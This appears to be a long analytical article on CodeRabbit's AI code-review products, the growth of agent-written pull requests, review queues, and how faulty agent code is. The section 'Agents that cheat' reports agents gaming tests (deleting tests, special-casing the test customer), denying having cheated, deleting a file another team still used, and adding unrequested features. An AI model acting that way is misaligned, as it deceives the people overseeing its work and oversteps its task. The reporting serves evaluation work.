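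The flaws in PHP that came to light in October 2026 show why released code is worth re-examining. PHP is a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, and its source code has been public for decades. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that PHP's developers issued emergency fixes on 21 October for two critical flaws, which security researchers had found in audits using OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws leaked early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily restricted access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reports that by 26 October attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation.

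The faulty code was public, but the researchers found the flaws with the help of AI models, which attackers can use too. The case gives PHP's own developers a good reason to scan their code, but it gives an online shop less reason to buy Deep Scans, because PHP's source code isn't in the shop's repository. CodeRabbit says a Deep Scan does not look for known vulnerabilities in the outside packages a program depends on, so customers need another tool or another part of CodeRabbit's product for that.

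In a November 2026 post copied by Releasebot, CodeRabbit invited developers to start with a free sample scan. It generally charges for Deep Scans by usage. The number of findings that customers confirmed and fixed would be better evidence that the scans are worth paying for than the total number of findings. A long list is not enough by itself, because it can include faults that nobody could exploit in practice.

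### Verify

Reading code can't always show how a program behaves when all its parts run together. On 18 November 2026 CodeRabbit opened a public beta of Verify, which starts the application from a pull request and uses it as a customer would. VibeTested's *CodeRabbit* (2026) reports that Verify builds test scenarios from the commits, code, existing tests and documentation, sets up the infrastructure to run the application and lists the user journeys that failed. A developer starts Verify with a comment on the pull request and can pass the failures to an agent for repair. Verify is free during the beta.

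AI in Testing Daily's *Runtime Harness Governance in QA* (2026) picks out two useful features of Verify. It separates bugs from failures to start the application, so a program that never ran can't count as a pass. It also bases its scenarios on the repository's documentation and existing tests, so the new code isn't judged against itself. An agent that missed the expiry date might also fail to write a test for it, but Verify could still find the date in the shop's documentation.

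Verify would then have to log in, obtain a token, make the token expire and try to use it. A test in which a customer simply logs in and buys something would pass with or without the fault. Whether Verify catches the fault therefore depends on which scenarios it chooses and whether anyone wrote down the 30-day limit. AI in Testing Daily advises readers to treat CodeRabbit's claims about reducing manual testing as unverified, which is reasonable for a product that was a few days old.

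### Agentic change management and issue tracking

CodeRabbit calls the combination agentic change management, meaning software that reviews, ranks and explains changes proposed by people and agents, then continues to examine the code after release. The company introduced it as a new product category. It overlaps with three older practices that most software teams follow, and the login code shows where they differ.

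| Practice | What it starts from | What it is for | In the login example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue tracking | A request or a reported problem | Deciding what to do, when, and who will do it | A ticket asks for customers to stay logged in for 30 days |
| Automated testing | A program and a set of expected results | Detecting behaviour that differs from those results | A test presents an expired token and expects a refusal |
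| Security scanning | Existing code or a running system | Finding weaknesses that an attacker could use | A scan reports the missing expiry check |
| Agentic change management | A pull request, and later the released code | Deciding whether to accept a change and who needs to look at it | CodeRabbit comments on the function, ranks the change and explains it |

The new category mostly combines older activities. Verify is a form of automated testing, and a Deep Scan is a form of security scanning. The combination may still be useful, since a fault found in released code can go straight back into review with its evidence attached. In the announcement, Gill and Singh also made the bolder claim that issue tracking is "dead".

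They argue that pull requests are replacing tickets as the list of work to consider, because code now often arrives before anyone has decided whether it is worth having. This is plausible for small repairs. If an agent has already corrected the expiry check, writing, ranking and assigning a ticket could take longer than reviewing the correction.

The argument is much weaker for work that has no code yet. A company still needs somewhere to record a fault that no agent has managed to fix, a feature that will take 20 pull requests, or a decision not to build something. Before an agent writes any code, the company may also want to decide whether customers should stay logged in for 30 days, because the answer affects fraud and customer service as well as programming. A pull request is an awkward place for that discussion, and some of the people involved would never open one.

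The Next Web wrote that CodeRabbit's claim that issue tracking is dead will stop being marketing on the day a named customer says it has dropped Jira for Triage. No customer appears to have said so by early December 2026. That isn't conclusive, since Triage had been out for less than three months and large companies rarely replace such a system quickly. But CodeRabbit's own products also count against the claim, because they still use issue trackers. Triage uses the priority of linked Jira and Linear tickets in its ranking, and CodeRabbit's reviews use tickets to determine what a change was meant to do. In September, a month after making the claim, the company gave customers a way to create Jira tickets in their own format.

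In February, CodeRabbit had made nearly the opposite case when it launched Issue Planner, which works inside Jira, Linear and similar tools and helps teams agree on what they want before an agent writes any code. The company said this would reduce rework. Planning first is still good advice when a change is large or hard to undo, and teams that do it will continue to need a place to keep their plans.

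## Whether code is now written faster than people can review it

Gill and Singh supported this premise with two figures in their funding announcement. GitHub was on pace to record 14 times more commits in 2026, and agents were opening 35% of pull requests at the companies that had adopted them most heavily. Both figures measure how much code people and agents produce. There is much less data on how long changes wait for review and how closely anyone reads them, which also affect whether reviewers are falling behind.

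### Fourteen times more commits

The Next Web traces the larger figure to Kyle Daigle, GitHub's chief operating officer. He wrote in April 2026 that there had been 1 billion commits in 2025 and that the rate was now 275 million a week, or about 14 billion a year.

The comparison almost certainly mixes commits with pushes. A push sends commits to GitHub, often several at once. The title of GitHub's *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025* suggests that Daigle's billion was a count of pushes. Other counts of commits for that year are much higher. *Software Collaboration Hits 5 Billion GitHub Commits* (Xu, Zamora and colleagues, 2026) puts the total close to 5 billion, and Xu works for GitHub. According to Conffab's *damn claude, that's a lot of commits* (2026), public repositories alone received 27.7 million commits in one week of September 2025, a rate of more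 than 1.4 billion a year.

GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), compares commits with commits. Commits rose from 12.9 billion to 34.3 billion in the year to 30 September 2026, according to Rojas (2026) in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*. That is a 2.7-fold increase, far below 14-fold.

Growth was faster towards the end of the period. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that GitHub recorded 7.38 billion commits in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. The month before, GitHub had blamed a seven-hour outage on record traffic. Engadget's *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months* cites the company's monthly totals of 1.4 billion for April and 2.9 billion at the time of the outage. The total is unlikely to have risen from 2.9 billion to 7.38 billion in a month, so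 GitHub probably counts commits in more than one way.

Even a consistent count of commits is a poor measure of review work. An agent may commit 30 times while preparing one pull request, but the reviewer reads only the combined diff. Many commits never reach a reviewer. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* reports that commits grew sixfold over the year while merged pull requests grew fourfold.

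Pull requests are the better measure, and they have also multiplied. GitHub says agents wrote the first draft of 110 million pull requests in September 2026, about six times as many as in March. Their share of all pull requests rose from 17% to just over 40%. By those figures, the total grew about two and a half times, from roughly 108 million in March to at most 275 million in September. The number of people able to review them can hardly have grown that fast. But GitHub's total includes personal projects whose owners merge their own changes without a reviewer, so it doesn't show how much of the increase went to reviewers.

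### Who opens the pull requests

The 35% comes from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. Jellyfish counts a pull request as an agent's if an agent's account opened it or made any of its commits. The 35% is for companies at the 90th percentile, so about nine in ten companies in the data had a lower share.

The share of pull requests that come from AI agents has risen quickly. *AI benchmarks what Jellyfish learned from analyzing 20 million PRs*, from early 2026, gives about 10% for the 90th percentile and 1% for the median company. Among heavy adopters, the share reached 14.5% by the end of February, according to Jellyfish's *The AI Divide Is Growing*. By August, when Jellyfish had data on 99 million pull requests from more than 1,300 companies, it was 48%. Gill and Singh's number was therefore already too low when they published it, and a current one would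 have strengthened their case. But their number describes the companies furthest ahead. At the typical company, the 1% share at the start of the year was too small to overwhelm reviewers.

These counts also miss agents that work through a developer's own account. According to *The Agent Ecosystem Impact Report* (2026), searching for the accounts of known bots finds only 3.3% of the commits made with Claude Code. Codex leaves almost no trace in commits but shows up in pull requests. GitHub calls its own 40% a minimum for similar reasons. Amplifying's *Agent Trends*, an outside count, found traces of agents in 32.5% of sampled public pull requests up to late September.

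Agents seem to be much less common in the software that other programs rely on most than on GitHub as a whole. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) examined 589,798 commits in 5,682 widely used repositories and found that the share with declared AI involvement rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. Disclosure is voluntary, so the true share is higher.

At the other extreme, Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing that its model wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, 2026). It also said that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. A company can be liable for misleading investors in such a filing, so these numbers deserve more trust than a marketing post, but they still come from a firm that sells the model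 and has unusually free access to it.

If Anthropic's engineers read code the way Google's did a decade ago, they could not keep up, because they would need 117 hours a week, 45 times Google's median of 2.6. Anthropic's engineers now spend more of their time directing and reviewing, but they must also be reading much less of each change or leaving much of the reading to software. Rojas (2026), in *An AI lab's code merges jumped from 2,500 a day last spring*, describes a similar surge at an AI lab, whose engineers were merging more than 30,000 changes a day by September. These cases show that agents can write code faster than people can read it, and that a company can keep merging code when that happens.

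### What has happened to review

One of the more direct measurements of delay comes from *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025), a study by Faros AI, which sells software similar to Jellyfish's. The study analysed records from more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. Developers in teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but review time was 91% longer and the average pull request was 154% larger. This is close to what CodeRabbit describes. However, the study was observational, and teams that adopt AI early may differ in other ways. It also predates most of the growth in agents, so the delays could be worse now, or teams could have adapted.

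The evidence on the size of pull requests is mixed. In its review of 2025, GitHub reported seeing more short pull requests with a single purpose, but gave no measurement. In its 2026 data, 87% of pull requests started by agents change more than one file, compared with 79% of the others. The difference is modest, and the number of files is a poor guide to review effort, since renaming a function can change 50 files and take a minute to check.

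Merges have risen along with submissions, so review is not a fixed limit. GitHub's users merged 1.3 billion pull requests in the year to September 2026, up from 402 million two years earlier. In early 2026 Jellyfish found that companies in the top quarter for AI use merged twice as many pull requests per engineer as low adopters. Reviewers may have become faster with the help of AI, or less careful, or some changes may be going in unread. Only the first would be good for the companies concerned, and merge counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

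Jellyfish's August report has some evidence on unread changes. At the median company, 0.7% of merged pull requests had been reviewed only by AI tools, and at the companies that did this most, the share was 3.5% or more. So very few companies have openly handed review over to software, even though agents open almost half of the pull requests at some companies. But the measure leaves out changes that neither a person nor an AI reviewed, and it counts a person who approves 2,000 lines after ten seconds as a human reviewer. It would not show whether, as Monperrus worries, people with long queues approve whatever looks right.

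Reviewers still reject some of the code that agents submit. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) introduced AIDev, a dataset of more than 456,000 pull requests by five coding agents in 61,000 repositories. Projects accepted the agents' changes less often than people's, although the agents' changes were structurally simpler. One developer used an agent to submit as many pull requests in three days as they had in the previous three years.

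In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at a smaller sample of 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code in 157 open-source projects. Maintainers eventually merged 83.8% of them. Just under 55% of the merged ones needed no further changes, so fewer than half of all the submissions were accepted as first submitted. Both studies cover agents from 2025, which were much weaker than today's, so current acceptance rates may well be higher.

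Reviewers usually have to read a change before rejecting it, and a change that needs three rounds of corrections can take longer than one that is right immediately. A common objection is that volume figures exaggerate the problem because people throw away much of what agents write. This is true of code that a developer discards before opening a pull request, since it takes up no reviewer time.

### Why a small increase can cause a long wait

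A simple model from queueing theory shows why teams can seem to cope for months and then fall behind suddenly. If changes arrive at random and a team reviews them one at a time, the average time from a change's arrival to the end of its review is:

W = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Capacity is the number of changes the team can review in a day, and arrivals is the average number that come in each day. Suppose a team can review 40 changes a day. If 30 arrive, the average change takes 0.1 day, or 48 minutes of an eight-hour day, including 12 minutes for the review itself. If arrivals rise by about a quarter, to 38, the average change takes half a day, five times as long.

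At 44 arrivals a day, the formula no longer applies because the backlog grows by four changes daily. After 20 working days, the team has 80 changes waiting, which is two days of work.

| What happens | Arrivals per day | Capacity per day | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal load | 30 | 40 | 0.1 day |
| Close to the limit | 38 | 40 | 0.5 day |
| Over the limit | 44 | 40 | Backlog grows by 4 a day |
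| Over the limit, but each review takes 10% less time | 44 | 44.4 | 2.25 days |
| Over the limit, but a quarter of changes skip review | 33 | 40 | 0.14 day |

The model assumes that changes arrive independently of each other, that review times vary randomly with a fixed average (an exponential distribution), and that the team works through a single queue in order of arrival. It also assumes that nobody gives up, hurries or stops submitting when the queue gets long. Real teams do all of these things, so few would let a backlog grow forever. They would probably skim the changes instead, which would lead to missed faults rather than delays.

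Agents break the assumption about arrivals, which makes matters worse. A developer can start ten agents at once and receive ten pull requests within the hour. Agents also work at weekends. Amplifying found that the agents it tracks open only 2.1% fewer pull requests at weekends than on weekdays. If the team in the example received 30 changes on each of seven days and reviewed 40 on each of five, it would get 210 a week but review only 200. Amplifying's data come from public projects, many of them hobbies, and agents inside companies probably keep more regular hours.

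By the table's figures, an AI reviewer that saved the overloaded team a tenth of the time on each review would stop the backlog from growing, though changes would still take more than two days. With 38 changes arriving, however, false alarms that wasted enough time to cut the team's capacity from 40 to 37 would turn a half-day delay into a growing backlog.

### Open-source maintainers

Volunteer maintainers of open-source projects have felt the pressure early, because anyone can send them a pull request and they can't hire more reviewers when submissions increase. A stranger can use an AI agent to produce a plausible change in minutes, but the maintainer still has to work out whether it is any good.

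GitHub acknowledged in its *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update* (2026) that rapid growth in contributions had strained several communities. Maintainers were handling more pull requests, issues and comments, according to IT Brief Australia. In response, GitHub gave them a way to cap the number of open pull requests, even though it sells a coding agent and benefits from activity on its platform.

In January 2026 tldraw, which makes drawing software, went further and announced that it would automatically close pull requests from outside contributors. It had received a growing number of entirely AI-generated changes from people who misunderstood the code and often didn't respond to questions. The policy also shut out people who write their own code, so the project gave up their contributions too.

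Some projects restrict AI-generated code for reasons unrelated to how much of it they receive, so their restrictions are not evidence that reviewers are overloaded. The council of Gentoo, a version of Linux, voted in April 2024 to forbid contributions made with AI tools, citing copyright and ethics as well as quality. QEMU, a program that imitates one kind of computer on another, decided in 2025 to decline AI-generated code mainly because contributors could not certify that they had the right to submit it.

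The low share of AI-assisted commits in widely used packages is consistent with the maintainers' complaints, because it measures only accepted code and the burden comes largely from code they had to read and reject. CodeRabbit's pledge to keep its reviews free for open source could help, but closing outside pull requests unread, as some maintainers do, takes less work.

### Submitting less and reviewing less

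Companies can also limit submissions, and more easily than volunteers can, because they employ the people who run the agents. A manager can ask developers to read an agent's work before opening a pull request, keep changes small, or have only a few open at once. This would bring submissions back below review capacity without new software, but it would give up some of the speed the company bought the agents for. Most managers will probably try to increase review capacity before they limit submissions. A cap makes most sense where the extra changes weren't worth much. "Completed work, not more code, is the output that matters," said Jay Parikh, the Microsoft executive in charge of its AI development tools, when GitHub published its figures.

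The other option is to review only the changes that carry some risk. In the example, letting a quarter of the changes through unread cuts the average time for the rest to about an hour, a far bigger improvement than reviewing everything 10% faster. A team can do part of this with simple rules, such as exempting documentation fixes and requiring a person to read anything that affects payments. CodeRabbit's Triage is meant for the harder cases, where nobody can tell from the file names whether a change is safe. How much a team can safely skip depends on how many faults the unread changes contain and how much damage those faults would do.

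## How faulty agent-written code is

Suppose the online shop asks an agent to add discount codes. The agent's code might behave wrongly, for example by taking the discount off twice. It might have a security hole called cross-site scripting, where the site prints back whatever a customer types into the discount box, so an attacker can slip in a script that runs in another customer's browser. The code might work but be hard to maintain because the discount rule is copied into the checkout, the invoices and the app, and the next developer might change one copy and forget the others. Or the agent might add the discount correctly but also add a loyalty scheme nobody asked for, which the team now has to review and maintain.

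Most studies of agent-written code measure only one or two of these kinds of fault, which partly explains why their results differ.

### CodeRabbit's 470 pull requests

Eight months before the Series C, CodeRabbit published its own comparison of 470 open-source pull requests on GitHub, *Our new report* (2025). Of these, 320 were co-written with AI and 150 were presumed to be human-written. The AI group averaged 10.83 issues per pull request, about 1.7 times the human group's 6.45. Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts* gives a fuller breakdown, and the table combines the two accounts.

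| Type of issue | AI rate compared with human rate |
|---|---|
| Critical | 1.4 times |
| Major | 1.7 times |
| Logic and correctness | 1.75 times |
| Error handling | Nearly 2 times |
| Security, overall | About 1.5 times |
| Readability | More than 3 times |
| Formatting | 2.66 times |
| Excessive reading and writing of data | Nearly 8 times, but rare |
| Spelling and testability | Lower than human |

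CodeRabbit's blog post also says security issues were "up to 2.74×" higher, which is presumably the figure for the worst type of security problem.

CodeRabbit acknowledged that it could not confirm who wrote each pull request. It looked for signs of AI co-authorship and assumed that a person had written any pull request without them. Such signs are easy to miss. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* looked for four kinds of signal and found declared AI involvement in 4.13% of commits in the first half of 2026, while an earlier analysis of 15 large projects looked for two kinds and found under 1%. If some AI-written code ended up in the human group, the true gap may be wider than CodeRabbit reported.

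A bigger problem is that the study probably used CodeRabbit's own reviewer to find the issues it counts. Help Net Security says "automated tooling" reviewed the pull requests, and CodeRabbit says in its press release that it sorted the issues with its own review taxonomy, but neither names the tool. If it was CodeRabbit's reviewer, the study counts comments from CodeRabbit's software, which may not all be real faults.

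The human results suggest that many of the issues rated critical were not critical. The 150 pull requests presumed to be human-written averaged 2.4 critical issues each. CodeRabbit now keeps that rating for dangers such as data loss, and the average human change seems unlikely to contain more than two of them. Critical and major issues made up 77% of the human total and 73% of the AI total. AI-written changes therefore had more critical and major issues because they had more issues of every severity, even though a slightly smaller share of their issues were that serious.

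Kodus, a rival seller of AI reviews, reports a similar ratio in *State of AI Code Review 2026* (2026). In a sample of 22,743 AI pull requests, it made 1.6 times as many findings per pull request as on other code. But developers implemented only 33% of its suggestions overall, and 34.5% of its suggestions about bugs. They may have ignored some good advice, so these rates don't measure precision, but findings clearly shouldn't be counted as faults.

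The size of the pull requests could also explain much of the gap. CodeRabbit counted issues per pull request, so if the AI-written ones were 1.7 times as long, equally good code would have produced the same ratio. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) used SonarQube, a static analysis tool, to examine 1,210 merged bug fixes by five agents, and the differences between the agents largely disappeared after adjusting for the size of the change. The two groups in CodeRabbit's study may also have done different work.

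CodeRabbit probably also overstates the certainty of its results. It used Poisson rate ratios, which in their basic form assume that issues occur independently and at a steady rate. If they did, an average of 10.83 issues per pull request would put the 90th percentile at about 15, but it was 26. Issues were clustered in some pull requests, so the confidence intervals are too narrow unless CodeRabbit corrected for this. The overall gap would probably remain after a correction, but the ratios for rarer types of issue are less certain.

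Finally, the study dates from December 2025, and the models behind the code are several generations old.

### What happens to agents' code after merge

Independent researchers have mostly studied code that projects had already accepted. One rough sign of its quality is how long a line lasts before someone changes it. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 repositories and analysed them in 88 ways. Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot, outlasted human code in more of these analyses than chance would explain.

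The result for Devin, an agent that works autonomously, depended on the method. When the researchers treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses showed people or agents changing Devin's code sooner than human code. But a single commit can rewrite a thousand lines, which is closer to one piece of evidence than to a thousand. After accounting for this, they found a difference in only 3 of the 22 analyses, and none when they compared code within the same repository. Code that lasts isn't necessarily good, since developers also leave code alone when nobody uses it or they are afraid to change it.

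A revert, in which a project undoes a change, is a clearer sign that something went wrong. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) studied 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. Five agents opened 33,596 of them, and people opened the rest. Within 90 days, projects reverted 11.5% of the merged human changes, 6.1% of Codex's and 14.5% of Devin's. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code did not differ significantly from the human rate.

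Kraishan also searched the added code for patterns that often indicate a security hole, such as a password written into the program. These patterns appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones. Claude Code was the exception at 9.5%, but its typical pull request had 495 changed lines, compared with 52 for a human one. People choose which tasks to give agents, and if they choose easy ones, the results will make the agents look more capable than they are.

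*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) is less favourable to agents. Across 182 repositories, agent-written code needed about as much maintenance overall as human code, but more of that maintenance was fixing defects, and agents introduced more security weaknesses. Agent-written code also created a larger maintenance burden in projects that merged more code without review. Rahman and colleagues, describing the study's figures, report that developers replaced agent-written lines to correct something at 1.49 times the rate for human-written lines.

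That last number depends on which later changes count as corrections. When Rahman and colleagues applied the same design to their own data, the result varied with how they classified the changes. Simple keyword rules agreed poorly with human judges, scoring 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Language models scored about 0.7, which is roughly how well two people agree with each other.

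These studies give little reason to think that merged agent code is 1.7 times as faulty as human code. But they don't refute CodeRabbit's result, because reviewers may have caught the extra faults before the merge. The case for investing in CodeRabbit also doesn't depend on agents being worse programmers than people. If projects undo more than a tenth of the human changes they accept, agent code that is only as good as human code still has faults worth catching.

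### Security tests

Veracode, which sells tools for finding security flaws, tested code that more than 100 models wrote for 80 coding tasks, before any reviewer saw it. Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025) reported the often-quoted result that AI introduced vulnerabilities in 45% of cases.

Veracode tested 11 new models on 80 tasks for the successor, its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). The average security pass rate across all the models it has ever tested was 56%, which Veracode describes as barely changed from 55%. That average would move slowly even if the new models were much better, because it includes years of old ones, but most of the new ones were not much better. GPT-5.5 did best at 68%, while six of the eleven scored between 50% and 53%. The models did especially badly on cross-site scripting, the hole in the shop's discount box, with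 a pass rate of only 15% according to Veracode's *2026 GenAI Report Infographic* (2026).

Veracode chose tasks that a programmer can complete in either a secure or an insecure way. Many everyday changes offer no such choice, so it doesn't follow that 44% of AI-written changes have a security hole. Kraishan's 2.9% is closer to what a team would see in an average pull request, although simple pattern matching misses holes that depend on context. Veracode also ran its tests before OpenAI released its GPT-6.2 models in November, but the tests are good evidence that models up to mid-2026 often used an insecure method when one was available.

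### Passing the tests and getting merged

A coding agent usually runs the project's tests before it opens a pull request. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, examines whether passing tests is enough for a pull request to be merged. METR used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects that grades solutions with automated tests. Four active maintainers of three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, nearly all of which had passed the tests, without being told which changes came from an AI. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

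Maintainers disagree about what is good enough, so METR also had them review 47 human-written solutions that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68%, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers would merge a model's work on 34% of the tasks, the model scores 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automatic tests. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or failed to solve the problem, so the tests had missed wrong behaviour as well as code that was hard to maintain.

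The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can respond to comments and try again. METR says better instructions might fix many of the problems, and it does not claim that the models could not write acceptable code. But it told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made the agents' task easier. All the models are now more than a year old.

Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a newer benchmark that tests the same thing on 150 tasks, with the help of more than 20 maintainers. Cognition, which makes Devin, says even the most capable models struggled. The benchmark's scores are not merge rates. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that a solution gets points for the criteria it meets but scores zero if it fails any that a maintainer would insist on.

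### Agents that cheat

An agent can also pass a test without doing the work. An agent told to make the shop's $50 delivery test pass could delete the test or add a line that gives free delivery to the one customer in the test. Researchers call this reward hacking.

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of such behaviour. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

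Gray Swan measured these rates in scenarios designed to offer shortcuts, so they don't show what share of pull requests contain a cheat. The rates also include behaviour that no reviewer would find in a diff. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The margins are wide, running from 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, but the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far larger, so a company's need for checks depends heavily on which model writes its code.

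Instructions also affect how agents behave. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, as did 34% of those that saw a cheat an AI reviewer had rejected. Rejected pull requests normally stay visible, so agents that consult a project's history might pick up bad ideas from them.

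Asking an agent whether it cheated may not help. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated and most would not admit it, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

There is much less evidence on working code that nobody asked for. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents, sorted by a language model. It labels 43.4% of them "overeagerness", the category closest to the unwanted loyalty scheme, and only 1.2% test tampering. Nobody has verified the complaints, and users are more likely to notice an extra feature than an altered test, so the percentages reflect what annoys people rather than how often each problem happens.

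### Whether better models will leave little to review

The investors' premise could fail if models improve so much that their code hardly needs checking. Some evidence points to progress. In Gray Swan's tests, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, more than three times the rate of its successor, Opus 5.5. METR found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality. Veracode's results show much less improvement, and none of the post-merge studies covers late-2026 models.

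Even a rapid improvement might not reduce the total number of faults, because the total also depends on how much code agents write:

faults = changes × faults per change

The total number of faults falls only if the fault rate falls by a larger factor than output rises. If the rate halves while output grows fivefold, there are 2.5 times as many faults. Agents opened about six times as many pull requests on GitHub in September 2026 as in March, so their fault rate would have had to fall by about five sixths in six months to keep the number of faults level.

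Pull requests per author rose by 20% in a report by Cortex, which sells software for engineering teams, according to ITPro's *AI is creating more software flaws*. Incidents per pull request rose by 23.5%, according to CodeRabbit's account of the same report. Together, these increases amount to about 48% more incidents per author. The report doesn't show that AI caused the increase.

More faults in total don't automatically make review a better purchase, however. Suppose a company pays $1 to review each change:

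| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per month | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Share with a fault | 10% | 5% |
| Faults | 100 | 250 |
| Cost of reviewing every change | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| Cost per fault | $10 | $20 |

The company has 2.5 times as many faults to catch, but pays twice as much for each one. That price is still low for a payment system, where one fault can cost thousands of dollars. If only one change in a thousand had a fault, the cost would be $1,000 per fault, and many companies would stop paying for reviews of low-risk code. The costs in the table are correct only if the reviewer finds every fault. If it finds half, each one it catches costs twice as much.

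## How many faults AI reviewers find

Suppose 100 changes contain 30 serious faults. An AI reviewer posts 60 comments on them, and 20 of those comments each identify a different fault. Its recall, the share of the faults it finds, is 20 out of 30, or 67%. Its precision, the share of its comments that identify real faults, is 20 out of 60, or 33%.

The other 40 comments are false alarms. If a developer needs ten minutes to rule each one out, they take nearly seven hours. The ten missed faults may take much longer. If each needs half a day to trace and repair after release, the team loses five working days, not counting any harm to customers, which could range from charging a few people twice to exposing everyone's address.

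The team could set the software to post only the comments it rates as likely to be correct. That would remove many false alarms but also some correct comments, because the ratings are imperfect.

| | Comments freely | Comments only when confident |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 60 | 25 |
| Correct comments | 20 | 15 |
| False alarms | 40 | 10 |
| Missed faults | 10 | 15 |
| Precision | 33% | 60% |
| Recall | 67% | 50% |
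| F1 score | 44% | 55% |

Many benchmarks rank reviewers by the F1 score, which is high only when precision and recall are both fairly high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The cautious setting has the better F1 score here, although it misses five more serious faults. Catching those five would mean 30 more false alarms, which would take up five hours of developers' time, or one hour per fault.

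That calculation assumes developers read every comment. If the false alarms lead them to skip half the comments, they will see only about 10 of the 20 correct ones, fewer than the 15 they would get from the cautious setting.

### Where benchmarks get their true faults

Measuring recall requires a complete list of the faults in the code, and nobody has one for real software. Benchmarks therefore use substitutes, each of which biases the score.

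One substitute is bugs that people later fixed. Researchers trace each fix back to the change that introduced the bug and check whether an AI reviewer would have caught it there. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) builds half of its benchmark this way. These bugs mattered enough for someone to fix them, but the method misses any that nobody has noticed. The tracing can also go wrong, because the last change to a faulty line isn't always the one that broke it.

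Greptile, which sells a rival AI reviewer, used the same method in a test of 50 pull requests, each with one target bug. According to Qodo's *AI Code Review Benchmarks*, that test doesn't penalize tools for unrelated false alarms, so a catch rate of 82% doesn't mean 82% accuracy. Qodo also competes with CodeRabbit, but its point is correct.

Other benchmarks use human reviewers' comments. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) converts these comments into tests that a corrected program should pass. The AI reviewers it examined found only a fraction of the issues people had raised, and often commented on different aspects of the code. This method favours AI reviewers that raise the same issues as people, and gives no credit for finding faults that people overlooked.

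A list of faults drawn only from human review comments may also favour easy ones, which would raise an AI reviewer's score. Yang and colleagues took the other half of their list from bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge. The best AI reviewer they tested found 79.6% of those, but only 64.2% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed.

Planted bugs avoid some of these problems, because whoever plants them knows where they are. Qodo inserted 580 issues into 100 real pull requests. But planted bugs may not resemble the mistakes that developers and agents make. The original code may also contain faults that nobody planted, and reporting one could count as a false alarm.

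### Martian's benchmark

The largest public comparison that includes CodeRabbit judges AI reviewers by what developers do after a review, rather than against a fixed list of faults. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Martian built it. Every day, Martian's software collects public pull requests on which AI reviewers have commented. A language model lists each reviewer's suggestions and the problems that developers fixed afterwards, then matches the two. Precision is the share of suggestions that match a later fix, and recall is the share of later fixes that match a suggestion.

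Martian has judged more than 500,000 pull requests this way. Among the 15 tools it ranked from 16 February to 20 April 2026, CodeRabbit had the highest recall, at 48.9%, and the second-lowest precision, at 51.2%. It resembles the reviewer who comments freely in the example.

Martian says it sells no coding tools, so it has less reason than a vendor to favour one reviewer. But two of the paper's twelve authors work for Greptile and Augment, whose products are in the ranking, and CodeRabbit employees gave feedback on the design.

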